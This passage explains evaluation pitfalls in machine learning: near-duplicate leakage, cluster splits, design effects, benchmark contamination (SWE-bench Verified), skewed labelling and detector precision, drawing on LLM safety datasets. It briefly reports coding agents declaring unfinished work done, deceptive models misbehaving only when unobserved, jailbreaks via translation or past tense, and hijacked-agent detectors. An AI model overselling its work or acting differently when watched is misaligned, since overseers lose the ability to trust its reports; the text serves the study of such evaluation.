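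Near-copies also affect which differences a system learns to ignore. Two molecules can have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space, which can change their effect on the body. Huang and colleagues counted 2,948 examples in the LIT-PCBA training sets where such variants had the same label and only 10 where the labels differed. A model trained on these data would probably learn to ignore the arrangement.

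Repeats also make it easier for a neural network to memorise individual examples. Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues (2024), in *SpanSeq*, cite earlier experiments showing this and add that the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, do little to prevent memorisation.

Deleting all the duplicates is not always right, because the copies may match how often the case occurs in real use. Ferrer Florensa and colleagues point out that slight variations on an example can also help a system learn.

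### Splitting by cluster

The standard remedy for leakage is to group related cases into clusters and put each cluster entirely on one side of the split.

1. Choose a measure of similarity. For proteins and peptides, biologists align two sequences and count the share of positions that match. For text, one option is to list every run of eight characters in each text and divide the number of runs that both contain by the number that occur in either. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity.
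2. Choose a threshold above which two cases count as related. Lavertu and colleagues used a 50% match for peptides. Ferrer Florensa and colleagues used 30% for a system that predicts where in a cell a protein belongs, because earlier studies had related similarity to location.
3. Link every pair of cases above the threshold, and treat all the cases that a chain of links connects as one cluster. Any two cases in different clusters are then less similar than the threshold.
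4. Assign whole clusters to the training and test sets so that each set has about the right size. Wyss, Mallet and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for RNA 3D Structure-Function Modeling*, also balanced the labels between the sets, using integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices.

If the developers tune the system on a separate validation set, they also need to make sure that the training set contains no duplicates of the validation examples or examples closely related to them. Otherwise they will tend to choose the settings that best help the system memorise its training data.

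If A resembles B and B resembles C, the chains in step 3 put A and C in the same cluster even if they have little in common. In a dense dataset, one cluster can end up containing almost all the examples. To prevent this, Lavertu and colleagues cut large clusters into tighter groups and deleted any training case that was still linked to a test case. This reduced their 11,059 peptides to an average of about 8,870 across the training, validation and test sets, a loss of a fifth.

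Other teams thin out similar examples before they split the data. Wyss and colleagues kept only the highest-resolution structure from each group of near-identical RNA molecules. This left 185 cases for the task of finding chemically modified parts of a molecule, about 30 of them for testing. Thinning removes a bias, but a test set that small gives a large standard error. Thinning can also leave too little data for training, and it biases the data towards whichever case represents each group. Huang and colleagues planned to release a cleaned version of LIT-PCBA but gave up because they would have had to discard so much data that the result would have been a new benchmark.

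A cluster split protects only against the kind of similarity that its developers measured. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), researchers trained language models to refuse harmful requests, using 250 requests from the AdvBench collection, and planned to test them on another collection, HarmBench. They first checked the two collections for overlap and found no duplicated prompts, even after standardising the text. But when they compared the requests by meaning, they found related intentions in both, so they did not claim that the collections were fully independent. A check that compares characters would miss two requests for the same poison in different words, even though a model could learn to refuse one from seeing the other.

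When the groups are known in advance, developers don't need a similarity measure. Fomin's test for malicious prompts used this kind of cluster split, holding out one whole dataset at a time. Developers can hold out users, devices or periods in the same way.

### When real use repeats the same cases

A developer might object that a cluster split underestimates accuracy, because near-copies of training cases also occur in real use. Spammers send the same message to thousands of people, and customers ask a chatbot the same questions every day. If 30% of cases in real use are near-copies of training cases, the accuracy in use is 78.7%, and the 70% measured on a cluster split is too low.

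The objection is correct when the share of familiar cases in real use matches the share in a random split. To measure that share, Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting a sample of real cases and finding how far each one is from its nearest training case. The developer then sets the threshold so that the test cases are about as far from the training set as the real cases are. This needs no labels because it only compares inputs.

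In the example above, suppose the developer finds that only 5% of real cases have a near-copy in training. The expected accuracy in use is then

0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 70% = 71.5%

This is an importance-weighted estimate with two kinds of case, familiar and new. If developers report accuracy on each kind separately, as Swelam and colleagues did for MiniRocket, users can weight the two figures by the proportions of familiar and new cases in their own use.

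For some tasks, the same subjects must appear in both the training and test sets. In three UCR datasets, the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced a recording, and a classifier cannot identify a pig that was absent from its training data. Even then, the test recordings should be made on a different occasion from the training recordings. In a UCR dataset for identifying people from the electrical activity of their muscles, each of the five people took part in a single session, and a random split divided the repetitions from that session between the training and test sets. A classifier could succeed by picking up something specific to the day, such as electrode placement, and fail when the same person comes back a week later.

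Timing also matters when testing spam filters. A random split puts some messages from a spam campaign in the training set and others in the test set, so the filter is tested on campaigns it has already learned from. In real use, the filter meets the first messages of a new campaign before anyone has labelled one. A random split can therefore overstate the filter's accuracy even if campaigns are as repetitive in real use as in the data.

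### Benchmark questions in a language model's training data

In the examples so far, the developers controlled both the training and test data. But companies train large language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where public benchmarks are also posted. When test questions or their answers end up in the training data, researchers call the benchmark *contaminated*.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. It has 500 programming tasks, each based on a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and the report and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and AI companies soon quoted scores on it in most major model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had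 stopped reporting these scores and advised others to do the same.

Contamination was one of OpenAI's two reasons. For every task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns to draw out what models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had memorised. A separate model judged how much task-specific detail each answer contained, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Every model tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when the prompt contained only the task's ID.

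OpenAI's other reason was faulty scoring. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the task description did not mention. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the error rate of 5 to 10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research organisation's website, gives as an earlier estimate. (Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed.)

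A model that works only from the description will usually fail a task with an unstated requirement, but a model that has memorised the project's later code can meet that requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the description did not require but that a later version of the software had introduced. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

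This is strong evidence that models had seen some of the tasks. It does not show how much of any score came from memory, because OpenAI tested for recall but did not compare each model with a version that had never seen the tasks. Models have probably seen more tasks than they can reproduce, since a model may have been trained on a fix without being able to reproduce it.

Evaluators can prevent leakage during the test. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. Evaluators cannot undo leakage that happened in training, and they usually cannot measure it because companies rarely publish their training data. OpenAI recommends publishing benchmarks behind a password and having developers filter their training data for *canary strings*, unusual strings of characters that benchmark authors put in their files for this purpose. Writing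 new tasks and keeping them private gives better protection but costs more. OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### How many independent cases a test set contains

Related cases within a test set cause a different error. For example, a test set might contain 520 prompts that ask a model for something harmful, written by filling in 52 templates with ten topics each. If a template gets a harmful response on one topic, it is more likely to get one on another, so the tenth prompt from a template adds less information than the first. The average score is still an unbiased estimate for the mix of cases the prompts came from, but the usual standard error formula understates how much it varies from one draw of templates to another.

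The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the test has n cases in groups of m. The loss on each case has variance σ². Any two cases in the same group have correlation r, and cases in different groups are independent. A group contains m cases and m(m − 1) ordered pairs of cases, so the variance of its total loss is

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)r]

There are n/m independent groups. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

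(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part outside the brackets is the usual result for independent cases, and the bracketed part is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that sample whole households or districts. The correlation r is also the share of total variance between groups. If group sizes differ, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

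Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. With r = 0.1, the 520 prompts have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so their effective sample size is about 274. If the model gives a harmful reply to 20% of them, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 from the usual formula. With r = 1, every prompt in a group would have the same outcome, and the effective sample size would be 52.

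Closely related prompts can change what a safety test supports. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs 299 prompts with no harmful reply to have less than a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate. This assumes the prompts are roughly independent. AdvBench's 520 prompts would be enough if they were, but an effective sample size of 274 would not.

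The formula also helps a team decide how to extend a test. Writing ten more prompts for each of the 52 templates doubles the test to 1,040 prompts but raises the effective sample size only from 274 to 359. Writing 52 new templates with ten prompts each adds the same number of prompts but raises it to 547. The effective sample size stays below 520, the number of groups divided by r, however many prompts the team writes for the original 52 templates.

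After a test, evaluators can estimate the standard error from the scores without assuming that groups are equally large or equally correlated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists use for the same purpose:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (usual) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If the system tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

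Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied this to the company's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages. The last column gives the effective sample size, calculated from the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective questions |
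|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. Miller's clustered formula can also be used to compare two models, by applying it to the question-by-question differences between their scores.

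The correlation between related examples depends on the quantity that the evaluator reports. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), researchers ran a language model on 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs and scored how likely each question was to have no answer in its paragraph. Scores for questions about the same paragraph were almost uncorrelated (−0.003), but when the researchers recorded only whether each score fell in the top 10%, the correlation was 0.064. A detector's false positive rate is an average of such yes-or-no outcomes, so its design effect should be calculated from those outcomes rather than the scores.

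### Redundancy in language-model benchmarks

Measured redundancy in benchmarks ranges from mild to extreme. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing whether language models have dangerous capabilities, used the eight-character comparison described above to check 200 questions about hazardous biology and chemistry for overlapping text. Treating questions with a similarity of at least 0.8 as repeats left 162 distinct ones, so a confidence interval based on 200 would be too narrow by a factor of 1.11. All the repeats came from one source, whose 66 questions formed only 28 groups. This method assumes that near-copies add no information and that all other questions are independent, so it would miss questions that look different but test the same knowledge.

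Comparing models' answers can reveal much more redundancy than comparing the text of the questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules. Across 30 models, the correlation between answers on the same rule averaged 0.9. This gives a design effect of about 40, so its thousands of questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error for a model that gets 75% right from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, and none of the four closest comparisons between leading models remained statistically significant.

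Red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, report the same problem in collections of harmful requests. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Another said that most of the harmful requests in the BeaverTails dataset reword the same few actions. These impressions from people who have used the data do not provide a value for r, but they make r = 0 an implausible assumption for such tests.

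A benchmark can lose most of its questions and still rank models correctly even if no two questions are alike, because a few hundred questions are enough to separate models of very different ability. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut HellaSwag, a test of common sense with about 10,000 questions, to one twenty-fifth of its size and largely preserved the ranking of models. They removed questions with similar wording or similar patterns of right and wrong answers, then searched for the subset that best predicted the full score. Their 400 questions predicted full scores with an average error of 0.62, compared with 0.89 for 400 questions picked at random. Most of the saving therefore came from how few questions are needed to separate the models, rather than from removing similar ones.

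## Skewed sampling and what the data leave out

Skewed sampling gives some kinds of case too much weight, as copies do for single cases, and it can leave other kinds out entirely. The skew rarely comes from a single bad decision, because a case must pass several steps to enter a dataset. The selection probability in the formula above is the product of the case's chances of passing each step.

### Where skew enters

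Developers usually start with a source that is easy to reach. In *Position*, a paper on the weaknesses of safety evaluation, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report that the resulting collections of harmful prompts usually hold only 100 to 500 items, mostly short, in English, limited to one turn and repetitive in structure. The researchers suspect this narrowness helps crude tricks succeed, such as translating a harmful request or putting it in the past tense.

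Researchers often run only part of a collection to save computing time, and Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Some researchers keep the harder prompts and others drop those they consider poor, often without documenting the choice. Two teams can therefore report results on the same benchmark after testing on different distributions of prompts.

Annotators also skew the data, partly because of the instructions they are given. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, needed pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to train language models to refuse harmful requests. Two public datasets mark one answer in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected", but these labels often did not match "safe" and "unsafe". In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators had chosen the safer of two answers, yet an automated judge found 82.2% of the chosen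 answers unsafe. In HH-RLHF, they had rejected the less helpful answer, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. A developer who read "chosen" as "safe" would have trained the model to give harmful answers. The team kept only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs.

Annotators' backgrounds matter too. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers use as a test set, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. Their seven annotators came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, and the team acknowledges that some classes, such as the abaya (a long robe worn in parts of the Middle East), were unfamiliar to them.

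Datasets can also go out of date. Volkov and colleagues note that ImageNet's pictures are from 2012 and may no longer represent some classes. Safety data probably age faster, because people stop using a jailbreak once models learn to refuse it.

Some cases never receive a label. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired. The paper contrasts this with arrest records, which cover many people but partly measure where the police were looking. Improving accuracy on the available labels solves neither problem.

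### Labels only for what the old filter caught

Selective labelling is common in content moderation, where reviewers mostly see what an existing filter flags. In an invented example, users send 100 harmful messages, 60 obvious and 40 disguised. The existing filter flags all the obvious messages and 4 of the disguised ones, and reviewers label those 64. The company then tests a new classifier that catches 95% of obvious messages and 20% of disguised ones.

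| | Obvious | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages in real use | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmful messages with a label | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Labelled messages that the new classifier catches | 57 | 0.8 | 57.8 |
| All messages that the new classifier catches | 57 | 8 | 65 |

The classifier's recall is 90% (57.8/64) on the labelled set but 65% in real use. Its recall on each kind of message is the same in both settings, but disguised messages make up 40% of the harmful messages in real use and only 6% of the labelled ones.

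Comparing the two systems on the labelled set is also misleading. The old filter has 100% recall on it because the set contains only messages the old filter caught. The new classifier has 90% recall and so looks worse, although in real use it catches 65 messages and the old filter catches 64.

Knowing that 40% of harmful messages are disguised might not be enough to correct the estimate. The old filter presumably caught four of the 40 disguised messages because they were poorly disguised. The new classifier could catch half of those four and almost none of the other 36, so the estimate from the labelled data would be too high even after reweighting.

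Reviewers can get evidence about the 36 harmful messages that the old filter missed by labelling a random sample of the messages it let through. This takes a lot of work when harmful messages are rare. If the 36 are among 100,000 passed messages, a random sample of 1,000 will contain 0.36 of them on average.

### Why an average hides a rare group

Divide the cases into groups that do not overlap, such as obvious and disguised messages or topics of conversation. The average error is then a weighted sum:

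R = Σ w(g) · e(g)

Here w(g) is the share of cases in group g and e(g) is the error within that group. A group that makes up 1% of cases can change the average error by at most one percentage point, even if the system goes from getting all of those cases right to getting them all wrong.

In Volkov and colleagues' data, 31,448 images show an object from just one ImageNet class, and 410 of these show it only as a toy, a drawing or some other stylised version. The classifier EfficientNetV2 gets 88.8% of all these images right but only 79.0% of the stylised ones. Since stylised images are 1.3% of the total, the lower accuracy on them reduces the average by only about 0.13 points. A developer who planned to sort cartoons would learn almost nothing useful from the overall accuracy.

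The weighted sum also helps to explain a gap between two distributions. Writing P(g) and Q(g) for the shares of group g, and e_P(g) and e_Q(g) for the errors within it,

R_P − R_Q = Σ [P(g) − Q(g)] · e_P(g) + Σ Q(g) · [e_P(g) − e_Q(g)]

The first sum is the part of the gap due to a different mix of groups, and the second is the part due to different errors within groups. For the misuse classifier, in the version where users' long conversations are also harder, the gap was 18 points (3.8% against 21.8%). By the formula, 16.5 points come from the mix and 1.5 from harder conversations.

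An equally valid version of the formula uses e_Q(g) in the first sum and P(g) in the second, and attributes 9 points to each sum. The versions differ because the two changes reinforce each other, and the overlap can be counted in either sum. The share of a gap that the mix "explains" therefore depends on the choice of weights.

Reporting error rates separately for each group avoids this ambiguity, but someone must define the groups first, and the rates for small groups are imprecise. Failures can also go unnoticed in a group that nobody thought to separate.

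### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the sampled distribution but not in real use. Training reinforces any cue that lowers the error, regardless of why it does so. Random splits do not expose shortcuts, because the cue works equally well in the training and test sets. Fomin's probes, for example, could recognise a dataset by its formatting.

The standard historical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

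The researchers trained a neural network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from both sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients when the two groups were tested separately. On the Indiana images, its AUC was 0.815.

The pooled figure was higher because telling the hospitals apart is almost enough to score well. In the pooled data, about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from NIH. A rule that always ranks Mount Sinai images higher therefore ranks the pneumonia image higher in about 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the positive-negative pairs that AUC counts. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule is right in half of those by chance. Its AUC is about 0.86 without any information about the lungs, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861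 on their test images. They also trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, so the shortcut was available from the image alone.

To check whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the disease was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital, the network scored higher on the pooled test but not in Indiana.

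This experiment shows that uneven prevalence can inflate a test score, but not that medical image classifiers generally fail at new hospitals. The networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on the Indiana data as on patients from the hospital where they were trained. The Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so every AUC there is imprecise. *CheXpedition* (2020) reports that models trained on another large X-ray collection generalised to a different institution without further training.

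### A test set that was harder by accident

Skew can affect even a carefully built test set. The main example is the dispute over ImageNet's replacement test set, which involved classifiers from 2018 or earlier. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) copied the original collection procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% on the old test set to 72% on the new one.

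At least ten paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website judged whether each candidate photograph showed the class in question. The share who said yes is the photograph's *selection frequency*. The team made three test sets of 10,000 photographs from the same candidates, each using a different rule about selection frequency, and checked the labels by hand. The original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

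| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies, class by class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the photographs with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published after AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning boom. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) suggests a reason. A strict filter removes unusual pictures, so the pictures within a class became more alike as the collectors demanded more agreement.

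Only the first rule was a real attempt to copy the original dataset. It should have worked, because its photographs had almost the same average selection frequency as the originals, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of the share of people who would say yes, and photographs with the same estimate can have different true shares, on average, if they come from different pools.

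As a simplified example, suppose that 90% of workers would accept a clear photograph and 50% would accept a doubtful one. Suppose also that 80% of photographs are clear in the original ImageNet, which had already passed a quality filter, but only 20% are clear in the new pool of candidates. If 8 out of 10 workers accept a photograph, Bayes' rule gives a 95% chance that it is clear if it comes from the original ImageNet, but only 52% if it comes from the new pool, where many doubtful photographs reach that score by chance. Matching photographs on their scores therefore makes the pictures in the new test set harder.

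Engstrom and colleagues tested this by showing each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder to recognise. They then reweighted the new set to match the original's true selection frequencies, which they estimated with a statistical model of the noise. The difference in selection frequency accounted for 8.1 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points. This calculation applies the gap formula to photographs grouped by selection frequency.

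The correction also weakens Recht and colleagues' argument that over-tuning to the old test set did not cause the drop in accuracy. In their results, each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. After the correction, the ratio was 1.01, give or take 0.09. Newer models no longer clearly gained more on the new photographs than on the old ones, though there was still no sign that they gained less.

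Several causes may contribute to the remaining 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the original photographs had to satisfy annotators twice, years apart, while the new ones had to satisfy only the later annotators, whose standards may have changed. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) notes that some of the new photographs date from 2012 to 2014, later than any in ImageNet, and finds more Instagram-style pictures in the new set.

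Faulty scoring is another possible explanation for the drop in accuracy. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that models lose points for naming an object that is in the picture but is not the official answer. They cite an estimate that 34.4% of the new photographs have several valid labels, against 30.0% of the originals, and report that the accuracy gap shrinks substantially under a scoring method that allows for this. The 4.4-point difference in the share of such photographs seems too small to produce the whole drop, unless the new ones are also harder to score fairly. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new photographs are mislabelled, assuming that the models they used to find errors behave alike on both sets. These explanations overlap, since workers probably disagree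 more about photographs with wrong or multiple labels, so their effects cannot be added together.

### Rare kinds of harm in safety training

Safety training data for language models can contain a skewed mix of cases. Kumar and colleagues trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on their cleaned pairs, starting from versions stripped of their built-in refusals. They tested the models on the harmful requests in three public collections, AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI. A language model sorted the prompts by type of harm. Seven categories, each less than 5% of the training prompts, together made up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the test prompts.

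The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts a model so that the safe answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one, with a penalty for moving far from a fixed reference model. The team's alternative, Staged-Competence, trains on the same pairs in three stages, from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer is closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Each stage gradually brings in its harder pairs, and the model at the end of one stage becomes the reference for the next.

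| Type of harm | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful answers after standard DPO | Harmful answers after Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| All seven categories under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
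| All categories above 5% of training | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

After standard training, the models answered harmfully almost twice as often in the rare categories as in the common ones. An overall average would have shown little of this difference. Weighting each category's rate by its share of the training data gives an overall rate of about 19%, compared with 22% for the actual test mix.

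Rarity is only part of the explanation. The models never gave a harmful answer about child sexual abuse, the rarest category in training, and did worst on the mixed category of other prompts, which was fairly common. Some kinds of harm are probably easier to recognise than others, whatever their share of the data.

The new method lowered the rate by about three quarters in both the rare categories (22 points) and the common ones (12 points). The team presents the larger point drop as a sign that the method helped most where there was least training data. The evidence supports the claim that reordering the training made the models safer in general, but not that it specifically compensates for missing data.

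The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison, because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged every answer. The team had human reviewers check 100 answers it had labelled unsafe and 100 it had labelled safe. The reviewers agreed with 93% of the labels, but found 13 of the 100 "safe" answers harmful. Most answers from a trained model are labelled safe, so that error matters more in the real mix than in the balanced sample. Averaged over the three test collections, the judge labelled 23.5% of answers unsafe for standard DPO and 9.9% for the new method. If 13% of "safe" answers were harmful throughout, the true rates would be about 33% and 22%. Those estimates are probably too high, because the sample included answers from models before safety training, where missed harms are likely to be more common. Still, the judge's rates may be further below the true rates than the paper's description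 of them as "mild under-estimates" suggests.

### Whether more varied data removes the problem

Many developers would reply that these problems come from small, narrow datasets, and that a large, varied dataset will include nearly every kind of case. In theory, as explained earlier, they are right if the model is flexible enough and selection depends only on the input and leaves out no kind of case.

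Some experiments support the reply. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on coloured digits, a standard test in which colour works as a shortcut. With 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on new data where the shortcut failed, against 82% for a model that saw only grey images. With 2,000 images, the gap narrowed to 3 points (90% against 93%). However, the paper treats colour as a favourable case because it is a simple cue whose link with the label changes strongly, and subtler shortcuts are harder to remove.

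Pooling hospitals also helped Zech and colleagues' network, which reached an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for the network trained only at NIH and 0.756 for the one trained only at Mount Sinai. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the reply. The pooled network was probably better, although its pooled test score was also more misleading.

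Volkov and colleagues found that large multimodal models, which train on very varied images and text, lost only 1 to 2 points of accuracy on stylised pictures, while EfficientNetV2 lost almost 10. The multimodal models still got fewer of the stylised pictures right (73% to 76%, against 79% for EfficientNetV2) because they were less accurate on ImageNet's classes to begin with. A small drop shows that a model is consistent, but the model can still be less accurate than one with a larger drop.

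Kumar and colleagues also repeated their experiment with 45,175 pairs from the BeaverTails dataset, about four times as many. After standard training, the average rate of harmful answers was 72% for the Llama model and 59% for the Qwen model, compared with 22% and 38% with the smaller set. The larger set was no more varied, because its pairs came from only 4,617 prompts, and its labels were noisier. The experiment therefore shows that more data alone is not enough, but it did not test the effect of four times as many distinct, well-labelled requests.

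The same paper contains the best evidence for the reply. When the team applied standard DPO to the models as originally released, with the makers' safety training intact, the resulting models gave harmful answers to at most 0.2% of AdvBench prompts, 0.7% of HEx-PHI prompts and 6.7% of SorryBench prompts. The makers' broader training is a plausible reason for these low rates. Another is that the makers may have trained on some of the prompts, since all three collections are public.

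Varied training data can improve a system, but they do not correct a skewed test set. A company that trained its message classifier on every known kind of disguise might raise its recall on disguised messages from 20% to 80%, and its overall recall from 65% to 89%. On the 64 labelled test messages, however, recall would rise only from 90% to 94%, because 60 of them are obvious.

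## Too few positive examples

A random sample of real use avoids the old filter's skew, but it may contain very few of the cases that a safety team wants to detect. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 100,000 random messages would contain about ten. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling of success, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8% of real coding sessions. At that higher rate, a team would still have to read about 5,600 sessions to find 100 cases.

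Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that as safety training gets better at preventing harmful answers, developers have fewer positive examples to train detectors on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) give a more worrying reason for the shortage in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. A deceptive model might misbehave only rarely, or only when it expects not to be caught, so its developers would have thousands of examples of good behaviour and a handful of bad.

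### What ten positives show about recall

Suppose a detector catches 9 of the 10 positives in a test set. Its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With a true recall of 55.5%, the detector would catch at least 9 of 10 random positives 2.5% of the time, and with a true recall of 99.75%, it would miss at least one of them 2.5% of the time.

With 90 of 100 positives caught, the interval is 82% to 95%, and with 900 of 1,000 it is 88% to 92%. Adding negatives does not narrow the interval, because recall depends only on the positives. A rival detector that caught 7 of the same 10 would have an interval of 35% to 93%, so the test could not show which detector is better. Near-copies among the positives would widen all these intervals.

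### Precision at the prevalence of real use

Recall describes the positives and the false positive rate describes the negatives, so under label shift both carry over from the test to real use. Precision depends on both classes and on their proportions. Take N cases, of which a share π are positive. The detector correctly flags N · π · recall of them and wrongly flags N · (1 − π) · FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

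precision = π · recall / [π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR]

The table applies this to a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate that reads a million cases.

| Prevalence | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of correct flags per false flag is the odds of a positive, π/(1 − π), times the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. This detector's recall is 90 times its false positive rate. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, recall must be about 10,000 times the false positive rate for a detector to produce as many correct flags as false ones. With 90% recall, this means a false positive rate of 0.009%.

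Lowering the false positive rate therefore raises precision far more than improving recall does. In a worked example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. Perfect recall at the original false positive rate would raise precision only to about 9%. The paper also recommends checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. The precision a team needs depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A precision of 8.3% may be fine if each flag takes a reviewer a minute to check, but not if it locks a user's account.

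Prevalence in tests is usually much higher than this. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors of compromised or abnormal behaviour in AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. One had an AUC of 0.879, detected 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. Its precision works out at about 80% on the test set, where half the sessions were attacks, but would be only 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks.

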